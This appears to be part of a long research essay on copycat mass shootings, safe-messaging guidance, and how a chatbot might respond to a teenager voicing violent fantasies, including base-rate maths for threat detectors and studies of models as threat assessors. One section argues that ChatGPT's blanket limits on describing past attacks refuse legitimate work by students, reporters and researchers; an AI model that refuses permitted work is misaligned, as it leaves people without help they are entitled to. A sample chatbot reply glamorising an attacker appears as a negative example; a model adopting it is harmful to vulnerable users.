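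### How researchers measure contagion

In January 2023, two men each carried out a mass shooting in California, two days apart. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, found no clear evidence that the first shooting inspired the second. Unrelated events often happen close together, so researchers ask whether attacks cluster more than they would by chance.

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, tested this with a kind of model that seismologists also use, in which each event raises the chance of another for a while. They applied it to American records of mass killings (at least four deaths) from 2006 to 2013 and school shootings from 1998 to 2013. The model is:

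N(t) = N₀(t) + n × Σ P(t, tᵢ)

- N(t) is the expected number of attacks on day t.
- N₀(t) is the number expected that day without contagion. It comes from a running average of the data, so that slow changes over the years don't look like contagion.
- n is the average number of further attacks that each attack directly triggers.
- tᵢ is the date of an earlier attack, and Σ adds up the contributions of all the earlier attacks.
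- P(t, tᵢ) is the share of the triggered attacks that should fall on day t. It equals e^(−(t − tᵢ − 1)/T) − e^(−(t − tᵢ)/T), which is largest on the day after the earlier attack and then shrinks.
- T is the average delay in days between an attack and those it triggers.

The table gives the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of attack | Number in the data | Further attacks triggered by each (n) | Average delay (T), to the nearest day |
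|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with guns | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 13 (4–47) |
| Mass killings without guns | 56 | 0.23 (0.04–0.64) | 12 (3–90) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | 13 (5–53) |
| Mass shootings with three deaths or fewer | 373 | 0.28 (0.00–0.62) | 38 (0–90) |

In the model, a mass killing with guns raises the expected number of such killings the next day by about 0.022. The average over the eight years was about 0.06 a day, so the risk rises by more than a third. Two weeks after the killing, the increase is less than 0.01. The average delay before a triggered attack is 13 days, and more than a third of triggered attacks would come later than that, although The Trace describes the effect as lasting up to 13 days.

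Triggered attacks can trigger others. If each attack leads to 0.3 more, those lead to 0.09, then 0.027, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. There would be 43% more attacks than without contagion, and 30% of all attacks would result from earlier ones. The uncertainty is large, since the ends of the confidence interval give multipliers of 1.14 and 2.27 instead of 1.43.

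Even 1.43 may be too high, because some of the triggered attacks might have happened anyway. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found that attackers planned for about ten months on average, though some attacked on the day they decided to. Someone who attacks within two weeks of a widely reported shooting had probably been thinking about an attack before that shooting. If the news only led him to act sooner, contagion did not increase the total number of attacks.

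Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate for those shootings is almost the same as for mass killings with guns, only less certain. Attacks close together in time were no closer together on the map, which would make sense if national news spread the influence. But the researchers did not measure news coverage, and they acknowledge that they tested whether attacks cluster, not whether coverage is the cause.

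### The critics' tests

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek checked whether the same 232 killings clustered in time more than 500 sets of randomly generated dates did. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they allowed that attackers might copy others over longer periods.

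Towers and two of her co-authors replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) that this test was not sensitive enough. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings fell within 14 days of the previous one. Random timing predicts 69% and the contagion model predicts 71%, which matched the real figure, but there were too few killings to distinguish the two predictions. The predictions differ more within the 14 days, because contagion predicts more killings than random timing does in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and these differences roughly cancel out by day 14. The contagion model fitted better when the researchers looked at each day separately, and it also did better on 102 killings from 2014 to 2017 that they had not used to build it.

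The reply is a sound criticism of the 14-day test. It also makes it fairly likely that mass killings cluster, but anything besides contagion that made several attacks likely in the same week would produce the same pattern. The criminologist James Alan Fox told The Trace that outside forces such as economic conditions could influence shootings, and that school shootings happen only in term time. The 2015 model allowed for seasons, days of the week and slow trends where the data showed them, but it could not rule out an unidentified short-lived cause.

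Fox and four co-authors (2021) counted news stories in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television programmes and on the Associated Press wire. They studied only mass shootings in public places, since most others get little national attention. These shootings led to a surge of coverage, especially in the first three days, but the surge did not lead to more shootings. Studying only public shootings makes sense if one attack influences another through the news, but it left them with a small sample, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

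Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, reached the opposite conclusion. Attacks cause coverage, so the two will rise together even if coverage is harmless. To account for this, they used natural disasters, which reduce news coverage of shootings for reasons unrelated to shooters. When disasters reduced the time that ABC's *World News Tonight* spent on shootings, fewer mass shootings followed. More coverage predicted more shootings for up to a month. An earlier version of the paper, which used data from 2013 to 2016, found an effect lasting four to ten days, so the duration is somewhat uncertain.

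This is the best evidence that coverage causes attacks, but it assumes that disasters don't affect potential attackers in any other way. Jetter and Walker also examined why coverage matters. Murders overall did not rise with news of shootings, so the news did not seem to make people more likely to kill in general. Attackers didn't appear to avoid the Olympics or the Super Bowl, as they might if they wanted the headlines to themselves. Mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks. The economists took these findings as a sign that people copy attacks that are on the public's mind, more than they calculate how to become famous.

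*Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) presents a newer model that separates attackers who died at the scene from those who survived. Using 200 public mass shootings since 1966, they estimate that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died, with an average delay of about 20 days. They suggest that trials and investigations keep surviving perpetrators in the news longer. But the interval for the 0.34 estimate runs from 0.09 to 0.81, and it is weak evidence that the effect exists, because their model only allowed values between 0 and 1.

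They also describe the wider research as mixed. For example, *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion but some signs of a subtle effect. The evidence that mass killings cluster in time is stronger than the evidence for what causes the clustering, and the argument that news coverage contributes to it relies largely on Jetter and Walker.

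### Copying a famous attack years later

The boy may admire someone who attacked before he was born. All these models would miss that kind of influence, because they test for effects over days or weeks, and slower changes become part of the running average. To find it, researchers examine individual attackers for evidence that they copied somebody. *When severe violence becomes a script* points out that the two kinds of research can have different findings without contradicting each other, since one covers whether attacks become more frequent and the other whether particular attackers copied somebody.

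Adam Lankford and Jason Silva (2024) collected 205 cases of mass shooters with a documented role model, such as someone they had named in their writings. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, the copycats attacked an average of about eight years after their role models, and nearly 80% attacked more than a year after. They were almost three times as likely as random pairings would predict to choose the same kind of place as their role model, such as a school.

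Some of the other similarities are weaker evidence of copying than they sound. Copycats were the same sex as their role models 98% of the time, but The Violence Project's *Research Summary* reports that 98% of American mass shooters are male, so two picked at random would match about 96% of the time. Copycats killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. Lankford and Silva consider several explanations, including worse planning, but role models are often famous because they killed an unusually large number of people, so most attackers would kill fewer.

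What a chatbot should leave out depends partly on what attackers take from role models. *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers* (Langman, 2017) examined 32 attackers who had left direct evidence of a role model's influence or of a wish for fame. Most saw the earlier killer as a hero or as someone like themselves, shared the killer's cause, or wanted the same recognition, rather than learning how to carry out an attack. One young man reportedly read a magazine article about a female school attacker every day until he attacked a school himself, and said afterwards that he had understood how she felt.

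Langman also describes five boys of 14 or 15 who attacked within two months of an earlier attack they had mentioned. They had done little research or planning and seem mostly to have imitated an attack they had just heard about. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that young teenagers may be more likely than adults to imitate a recent attack.

Attacks in one country can influence attacks in another. Pacific Standard's *Does the Media Cause Mass Shootings?* mentions a 1999 analysis in which mass murders in Australia, New Zealand and Britain seemed to have influenced one another over many years. de Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025) found few copycats outside the United States, though in countries with more attacks, local attackers had become role models too.

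Copycats might still have been dangerous without a role model. Langman stresses that earlier attacks don't cause later ones in any simple sense, and an angry man who had never heard of one killer might have found another. The evidence is more useful for identifying what kind of influence to look for. In Lankford and colleagues' study of the Christchurch attacker and seven people who copied him, the copycats resembled him in ideology, background and social isolation. A boy who feels alone and finds an attacker who felt the same is therefore more worrying than one who only knows a lot about the attacker.

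### What research on suicide adds

Evidence on suicide reporting is much stronger, partly because suicide is far more common. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Suicide reporting in general had no clear association with deaths, which suggests that the problem is how the media cover certain deaths rather than any mention of suicide.

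NPR reported that American suicides rose 10% in the months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* used a model to explore how this might have happened. In the model's estimates, contact with the memory of someone who had died by suicide tripled among people already thinking about suicide, which made deaths among them more likely. Among people who had not been thinking about suicide, it rose more than a thousandfold, presumably from almost nothing. Many more people in the model therefore began to think about suicide, which matched a rise in calls to a national helpline. News of a death may therefore both increase the danger to people already at risk and put others at risk, though these are estimates from a model, not observations of individuals.

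Reporting can also help. In 2022, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined randomized trials of stories about people who had lived through a suicidal crisis. The stories reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small benefit, but did not clearly make people more willing to seek help.

Changing the coverage of suicides seems to have saved lives in Vienna. In 1987, the city's newspapers agreed to stop reporting suicides on the underground in dramatic detail, and suicides and attempts there fell by about 80% within six months. There was no comparison city, but the fall was large, sudden and lasting.

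These lessons may apply to mass violence, since the Violence Project found that 70% of mass shooters had made suicidal statements or attempts beforehand. But many people who read about a suicide are already close to suicide, while very few people are close to committing a massacre. An attacker also has to want other people dead, choose victims and prepare. The 13% and 30% figures shouldn't be applied to attacks, though the finding about method is a good reason for caution.

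### Safe messaging about mass shootings

Safe messaging means speaking about suicide or mass violence in ways that don't encourage imitation. For mass shootings, campaigns such as No Notoriety and Don't Name Them ask the media to deny attackers fame. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) argues that audiences probably wouldn't accept a complete ban on names and recommends Mother Jones' milder suggestions, such as using the name less and avoiding photographs that make the attacker look impressive. Lankford and Eric Madfis (2018) summarized their proposal in a title, "Don't name them, don't show them, but report everything else."

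The table combines these ideas with the usual advice to journalists.

| Advice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use the attacker's name rarely or not at all | Some attackers want fame, and others see that they get it |
| Avoid portraits, especially posed ones | They can make him look powerful and give admirers a style to copy |
| Leave out his slogans and writings | He often wrote them to win followers |
| Don't rank attacks by the number of deaths | A ranking gives the next attacker a record to beat |
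| Leave out weapons, preparations and the order of events | Someone planning an attack could use them |
| Don't give a single cause, such as bullying | Readers with the same problem may see violence as the natural result |
| Describe the victims and the lasting damage | Readers learn about the people he harmed, and he gets less of the story |
| Explain warning signs and where to get help | Friends and relatives often hear something before an attack |
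| Include people who got through a similar crisis | Stories of coping slightly reduce suicidal thoughts and may work here too |

The evidence behind these items varies. Langman's cases support the advice about fame and flattering portraits. Most of his attackers weren't looking for instructions, so the advice about weapons and preparations rests on common sense and research into suicide methods. The idea that coping stories would calm someone who wants to kill other people is an extrapolation.

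### Whether withholding names prevents attacks

None of the studies described here tested whether fewer attacks happen when the media withhold attackers' names. Silva told PsyPost that the findings on copycats "directly support" efforts to withhold them, because copycats depend on the media for information about their role models. But he and Lankford studied attackers who had found that information, and didn't compare them with places or periods in which the media withheld it. Jetter and Walker come closest, but they measured how much airtime shootings received, regardless of whether the reports named the attacker.

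New Zealand's prime minister refused to say the attacker's name after the 2019 attack in Christchurch, but he still had imitators. This doesn't show that her refusal was useless, because other people published his name and shared his video, and he might have had more imitators if she had named him.

Directly testing whether withholding attackers' names prevents attacks would take decades. Diouane and Silver's data contain 123 American public mass shootings since 2000, or about five a year. Suppose every news organization stopped naming attackers and attacks fell by 30%, which is about as much as the 2015 contagion model would allow. Researchers would need roughly 30 years of data before the change and another 30 after it to have a good chance of detecting the fall. The case for using names less is that it could plausibly prevent attacks and would take little away from news coverage, since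 most readers can understand an attack without knowing the killer's name.

### From the news to a private conversation

People withhold attackers' names mainly to deny them fame, but that reason has little force in a private chat, where repeating a name the boy has typed makes the attacker no more famous. Refusing to say the name would look silly and might make it seem more powerful. The chatbot can simply write "he". It should still avoid telling him how well known the attacker became, because the prospect of fame may attract the boy.

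Identification with an attacker matters more in a chat than in the news. A newspaper profile may mention that an attacker was lonely, and a lonely reader may notice. In a chat, the conversation may already show that the boy is lonely, and the chatbot could easily tell him that the attacker was too. Many users would take that as empathy, but in Langman's cases, a feeling of similarity was one of the things that connected later attackers to earlier ones. A chatbot could also give the boy a new version of the attacker's story every night, while the young man with the magazine had only one article to reread.

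Details of method may also be more dangerous in a chat, because the boy can ask about anything he doesn't understand. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that copying is more common in crimes such as theft, where the media provide usable instructions. He found it rarer in violence that expresses anger, where people usually lack the motive rather than the method. This fits Langman's findings. If Surette and Langman are right, withholding methods from the boy would reduce his ability to carry out an attack more than his desire to.

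Broadcast coverage may also raise risk just by reminding many people of an attack at once, as the anniversary finding suggests. A single chatbot reply can't do that, but a chatbot could still take the date into account and be more careful with a teenager who asks about an attacker a few days after a widely reported shooting.

A journalist has to write for every possible reader, but the chatbot already knows from the boy's question that he admires the shooter. Lankford told PsyPost that an unhealthy interest in a past mass shooter is a serious warning sign, however long ago the attack was.

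### OpenAI's limits on past attacks

OpenAI applied some of these ideas on 30 October 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would start giving everyone less detail about past mass attacks and attackers, even when the information is available elsewhere online. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including by describing the weapons and equipment or how the attacker got them. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Constantin reported that people can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities and how to recognize warning signs.

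The limits match the evidence reasonably well. A reconstruction of an attack could help someone plan another, or give someone who fantasizes about violence a scene to rehearse. A comparison of death tolls can serve as a ranking of attackers, and a detailed profile of an attacker gives an admirer more to identify with. Withholding facts that are available elsewhere also makes some sense, because a chatbot can gather scattered details into one account and answer questions about it.

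The limits can block legitimate questions because they apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". OpenAI recognized in April that people bring up violence because they are following the news or trying to understand what happened. A student writing about gun laws may need to know how an attacker got his weapons, since that is what the laws are meant to control. A reporter checking an official account of a slow police response needs to reconstruct the order of events. Lankford and Silva had to compare the harm that attacks caused to find that copycats kill fewer people, and a criminologist who asked ChatGPT to help with a similar analysis might now get a refusal. Threat assessors need to know what an attacker wore and which date he favoured to recognize that a teenager is copying him.

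These people can use libraries, court records and colleagues, so most of them lose only some time. The effect is worse for a curious teenager, who may turn to an online group that celebrates attackers. A uniform rule has the advantage that nobody can get round it by claiming to be a journalist. OpenAI could keep that advantage and hinder these users less by giving verified researchers and reporters fuller access, or by letting ChatGPT discuss gun purchases and police failures across many attacks without describing any one attack closely.

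It will be hard to tell whether the limits work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not said which measurements its first Community Safety Report will include. The number of refusals would show how often ChatGPT applied the limits, but not whether it had turned away admirers or students. A more useful report would include a sample of the refused questions, with independent reviewers' judgements of how many seemed worrying. It would also include the results of tests in which people posing as students tried to get a sober account of a past attack.

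### Rewriting a reply to the boy

Suppose that a chatbot answered the boy's question about the attacker like this:

> He was a quiet, very intelligent student whom other pupils bullied for years. He felt invisible, a bit like you've described. He planned the attack for months, and it became one of the deadliest of its kind. People around the world still read his journals.

Every sentence could be true. But the reply makes bullying the cause, points out that the boy is like the killer, admires the planning, ranks the attack and promises lasting fame. It doesn't mention anyone who died. A version that followed the guidance might read:

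> He was unhappy and angry, and he killed people who had their whole lives ahead of them. Their families are still living with it. A lot of what people say about him online is myth, and he wasn't a hero. Plenty of people have felt just as angry or alone and got through it without hurting anyone. You said you admire him, and earlier you said you keep imagining everyone at your school dead, so I'm more interested in how you're doing. What's been happening at school? Is there an adult you trust who knows about any of this?

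The new reply still answers the question. It describes the attacker as unhappy and angry because that is true of many people and doesn't make his violence seem inevitable. It leaves out the bullying, which may have been real, because a boy who is also being bullied could take it as a reason to commit an attack himself.

The sentence about people who got through it draws on suicide research, and no trial has tested it on someone with violent fantasies. If the boy replied that those people were weak, the chatbot should drop the comparison and return to what has been happening at school. If he asked why it wouldn't describe the man in more detail, it could explain that some attackers had compared themselves with earlier ones.

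## Whether a model can tell a fantasy from a plan

Under all four views, the chatbot should treat the boy differently once it believes he means to kill people. To do that, it has to work out from his messages whether he is imagining an attack or preparing one. Nearly everyone who sends a message like his first one is harmless, so even a very accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

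### How common violent fantasies are

Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets (1993) found that 68% of American undergraduates had had a homicidal thought, most commonly triggered by feeling personally threatened. A follow-up study found almost the same rate. The psychologist David Buss later questioned 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers, for what the University of Texas at Austin (2005) called the largest study of homicidal fantasies ever conducted. According to figures from his book that Dayton Daily News reprinted, 91% of men and 84% of women had had at least one vivid fantasy of killing someone.

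Plans to kill are much less common than thoughts of killing. In *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, a survey of 5,726 Chinese adolescents, 9.9% reported murderous thoughts, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparations and 0.6% attempts. The last figure would mean that about 34 pupils had attempted murder, so some were probably counting bad fights or not answering seriously. But the steep fall from thoughts to preparations is plausible.

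These surveys mostly cover thoughts of killing in general, so a student who once pictured a bully's death would count. The boy keeps picturing the death of everyone at his school, which may be much rarer.

Mass attacks are far rarer than any of these thoughts. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used a database of all 168 American public shootings from 1966 to 2019 that killed at least four people, about three a year. Only 13 of the 170 perpetrators attacked a school for children, roughly one every four years.

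Even explicit threats far outnumber attacks. Riedman estimates in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* that people make about 100,000 threats against American schools each year. Even by a much broader count of school shootings, which reached 145 in the 2020–21 school year (Education Next, 2023), there were almost 700 threats for every shooting. The magazine argues that with so many false positives, schools and police could never use a profile to identify the real attacker.

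### What a 99% accurate detector would find

Suppose that 100,000 users tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, and that 10 of them would go on to attack someone. A detector reads their chats and correctly classifies 99% of those who would attack and 99% of those who wouldn't. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real rate of attacks among such users, and a real detector would probably be less accurate.

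| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1,009.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.2 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The detector flags about 1,010 people, of whom about 10 are dangerous. It finds nearly every attacker, yet 99 out of every 100 people it flags would never have attacked anyone. The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are dangerous = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

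Here p is the share of users who would attack, s is the share of attackers the detector catches, and c is the share of harmless users it leaves alone. When p is tiny, the share of flagged users who would attack depends mostly on c. For that share to reach half, the detector would have to leave 99.99% of harmless users alone.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge such a system. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99,990 of the 100,000 users, which makes it more accurate than the detector, but it would be useless because it would miss the other 10. *The Contextual Imperative*, a paper on using language models in forensic risk assessment, similarly argues that accuracy scores ignore the fact that some errors do more harm than others.

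Wrongly flagging a harmless user does much less harm if the chatbot responds with a gentle question than if the company reports the user to the police. Answering a question that takes 20 seconds would take the 1,000 harmless users less than six hours in total, while reporting them all would send police to 1,000 homes for no good reason.

Someone might accept 100 mistaken visits to stop one massacre, but if only one user in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be 1,000 mistaken visits for each correct one.

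A second check helps a great deal if it draws on new information. Suppose the company checks the 1,010 flagged people again with a method that is also 99% accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first check's. About 20 people would still be flagged, and half of them would be dangerous. A second model reading the same chat wouldn't achieve this, because it would tend to misread the same ambiguous sentence the same way. Asking the boy a question, or talking to his parents or teachers, would add new information.

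### Eight warning behaviours

Threat assessors look for changes in what a person does. In *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight behaviours that suggest the risk of an attack is rising.

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, asked about all eight behaviours in an online survey of 257 people in the United States and Canada who had threatened someone with violence. After the threat, 133 committed or attempted a violent act and 124 did not. The table describes each behaviour and what a chatbot might see of it, and gives the number of people in each group who reported it.

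| Behaviour | What it means | What a chat might show | Violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions that would help with a plan, but not what the user does offline | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause | The same subject in chat after chat, in an angrier tone | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as like earlier attackers | "I'm just like him" | 62% | 16% |
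| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, perhaps to test whether one can do it | Nothing, unless the user mentions it | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | A rush of messages, but not the user's movements | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | A statement of intent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation and a belief that only violence is left | "There's no other way" | 61% | 19% |
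| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | A request for help with wording the threat | 83% | 73% |

Violent participants reported an average of 5.3 of the behaviours, and the others reported 2.1. The two groups differed little on direct threats, partly because everyone in the survey had made some kind of threat.

When Almond and colleagues considered the behaviours together, pathway behaviour, energy bursts and novel aggression were the strongest predictors, each associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence. A chatbot would have trouble detecting two of these, because energy bursts and novel aggression happen mostly offline. The behaviours it can detect best, such as identification and leakage, added little predictive value once the researchers accounted for the other three.

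The survey relied on people's own accounts, given afterwards, and counted a shove as violence. About half of the participants had been violent, which makes the warning signs look more useful than they would be among ordinary chatbot users. Leakage was about 4.4 times as common in the violent group. If the same ratio held for the 100,000 hypothetical users, leakage would raise a person's chance of attacking from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,250. The ratio could be higher for mass attacks, but it would have to be enormous for one sign to identify an attacker on its own.

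Text can also show changes that aren't on the list of eight. Deisinger's summary of warning behaviours includes longer-term characteristics of lone terrorists, one of which is a change in how the person thinks and talks. His language becomes more strident and humourless, and his anger turns into contempt or disgust. A model could notice this over several months of chats, though a teenager's language also changes for many other reasons.

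### What attackers said beforehand

For the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018), Silver, Simons and Craun examined detailed police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They found that 56% had leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18. On average, the people around each attacker had noticed four or five worrying behaviours, but no bystander had reported the leakage to the police.

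In the larger database, Peterson and colleagues found that 79 of the 170 perpetrators had leaked their plans, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools for children. Of those 79, 35 had mentioned a mass shooting specifically and 44 had talked about violence more generally. A chatbot that responded only to a specific plan would have missed more than half of those who gave any warning.

Leakage was more common among perpetrators who had been in counselling or been suicidal, and fame-seeking explained it less well. Peterson and colleagues suggest that leakage may often be a cry for help. That would be encouraging, because someone asking for help may answer a question honestly.

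Both studies included only attackers, so their leakage rates don't show how often people who leak go on to attack. Silver and colleagues warn against using their findings as a checklist or to predict who will become violent.

Comparisons with people who didn't attack have given mixed results. Leakage was much more common among the violent participants in the survey of people who had made threats. But Almond and colleagues also describe earlier research on school shooters and terrorists that found no difference in leakage between attackers and people who had raised concern but not attacked. The people in that second group had already come to the attention of threat assessors, perhaps because they had leaked something.

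### What changes between the boy's messages

The boy's request for a story adds little to the concern raised by his first message, because people who like violent fiction often ask for such stories. His admiration for a past attacker adds somewhat more. It would be more worrying if he began to identify with the man. Meloy, Mohandie and colleagues (2015) say in *The Concept of Identification in Threat Assessment* that identification can include wanting to imitate previous attackers and often to surpass them. "I admire him" could become "I understand him", then "I'm like him", then "I'd do it better". A chatbot should pay particular attention if the student in the story changes from "he" to "I", although many novelists write in the first person.

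The real school and the named classmates matter because they make the setting a place he can actually go. In the FBI study, seven of the eight attackers under 18 targeted their own school or a former one. Still, most teenagers who write about their own school don't intend to attack it.

A date matters because it leaves less time to find out what the boy means, and because a passing image of violence usually lacks one. If he says the date belongs to the story, the chatbot can check whether the story has mentioned it. The answer won't prove anything, but a date that appears nowhere in the story is harder to dismiss as fiction.

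The boy hasn't said whether he could get a weapon. Access to one would make an attack more feasible, but many families own guns or kitchen knives without any member planning violence. If he tried to get a weapon soon after naming his classmates, that would be much more alarming than a gun that has been in the house for years.

He hasn't said goodbye to anyone either. Farewells, apologies and giving away prized belongings can be signs of suicide, and Silver and colleagues found that nearly half of the attackers they studied had been suicidal beforehand. In 30% of cases, the attacker had prepared a message claiming credit and explaining the motive. A chatbot should therefore treat a request for help with a letter for people to read "afterwards" as a warning sign, even if the letter contains no threat.

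These signs mean more together than separately, but a chatbot shouldn't treat each as independent evidence. Once the boy sets the story in his own school, he will naturally include his classmates, so their names add less than they would in a new conversation. Timing also matters. Five messages in ten minutes may come from a boy testing how far he can push a chatbot. If they arrive over six weeks, while he stops mentioning friends and summer plans, they look more like a growing preoccupation.

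### What the chatbot could ask

Asking is the easiest way for a chatbot to get new information, but many models do it poorly. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations that varied in, for example, instructions and reasoning settings. Each configuration talked with 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o graded the transcripts after the researchers checked its ratings against clinicians'.

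The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Some models can evidently respond supportively without finding out what they need to know. The patients' problems included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, but the benchmark didn't test conversations with people who might attack others. A model that asks about suicide well could still be too timid, or too accusing, when someone talks about killing classmates.

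After the boy's fifth message, the chatbot should ask directly whether he means the day in his story or a day in real life. If he means real life, it could ask whether he has a way to do it and whether he is also thinking of killing himself, but it shouldn't ask for details of the attack. It should get him to a person who can help as soon as he confirms that he means it, without finishing a questionnaire first.

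After the earlier messages, gentler questions would be more useful. "Do these pictures frighten you?" may help distinguish unwanted intrusive thoughts from a fantasy he enjoys. "Have they changed lately?" could reveal a trend that one message can't show. "What has stopped you from acting on them?" might lead him to mention a brother he loves or a teacher he trusts, but it implies that he has considered acting and would be wrong for someone who only wanted a horror story.

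Asking a user whether he has a plan is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, because he may lie. If he says "it's just a story", the chatbot has learned little, since a harmless writer and a careful attacker would both say so. If he says he has a plan, his answer is much more informative, because few people would say that if it weren't true, except as a joke or a test.

The chatbot can question the boy without breaking OpenAI's rule against questioning users to decide whether to refuse. It can decline to write about the real classmates whatever he answers, and use his answers only to decide what help he needs.

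Even clinicians disagree about how serious a conversation is. When Vowels and colleagues had several clinicians rate the same transcripts, pairs of them agreed on the level of severity 75% of the time, and only 66% of the time for suicide. The evidence wouldn't justify a chatbot giving a precise probability that the boy would attack.

### Remembering earlier conversations

The boy might send his first message on Monday and open a new chat on Thursday to ask for the story. Without a record of Monday's message, the chatbot would receive only a request for horror fiction. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to address this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

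OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% on harm to others and 39% on suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI gave no starting rates and didn't say whether these were relative increases or percentage points. If a model had responded safely in half of the long conversations, a 16% improvement could mean a rise to 58% or to 66%. For the 52% improvement to be possible, the starting rate must have been about 66% or lower if the increase was relative, and 48% or lower if it was in percentage points. Either way, before the update the model had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the cases across conversations.

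The company designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use may have been much lower. It didn't report how often the summaries made ChatGPT suspicious of a harmless person. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, but most everyday chats have nothing to do with violence. A better test would include horror writers, worried parents and people with intrusive thoughts. The published figures also don't compare groups of users, such as teenagers and adults or speakers of different languages.

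The notes can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. The most damaging mistake for the boy would be to confuse him with the student in the story. "User asked for a story about a school killing" and "user described killing people at school" could come from the same chat, but only the second would make a later question about school look sinister. If he had said the thoughts frightened him, a good note would record that too.

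A reassuring note can be just as misleading. CNA's *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026), a report on behavioural threat assessment, describes several cases in which assessors had decided months before an attack that the person wasn't a threat. They didn't repeat the assessment when new concerns arose, so they missed later changes. If Monday's note says that the boy was only writing fiction, ChatGPT should still be ready to revise that judgment on Thursday.

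### Tests of models as threat assessors

For a doctoral dissertation, Riedman asked six language models to rate the severity of six fictional threats against schools, based on 1,000 real ones, and compared their ratings with those of 245 police officers. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' average and varied less. Riedman suggests that a model could be the only assessor in a rural school without trained staff. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the threats were invented, so nobody could check whether the models or the officers were right. Six scenarios are also too few to show that the two groups judge threats equally well.

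Even when someone has made a threat outside a chat, it can be hard to establish whether they meant it. K-12 Dive describes a study co-written by Riedman in which 40% of school threats were difficult to identify as real or a joke.

In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and two trained assessors look for the eight warning behaviours in one anonymized case. All three agreed on every behaviour. GPT-4o took less than two minutes, while each assessor took two and a half to three hours.

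The model did less well on ten longer-term characteristics, though the two assessors also disagreed about some of these. When the researchers reworded one item, GPT-4o changed its answers on two others, including whether the man had a history of criminal violence. Meloy, a co-author, owns the assessment tool they used and earns money from it. GPT-4o also worked from an organized case file of 2,850 words. The boy's chatbot has five messages, which leave out most of what an assessor would want to know.

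Models may also overestimate danger. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented case descriptions, models consistently gave higher risk scores than human experts and often recommended more intensive measures. Their assessments focused particularly on a person's history. Because the cases had no real outcomes to check the scores against, it's possible that the experts underestimated the risk, but a company that relied on such a model would probably face more false alarms.

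Models also raise false alarms on easier tasks. Moore and colleagues used a model to search real chat logs, and it was wrong about more than a third of the messages it flagged, even though it only had to recognize a violent thought, not decide whether anyone would act on it.

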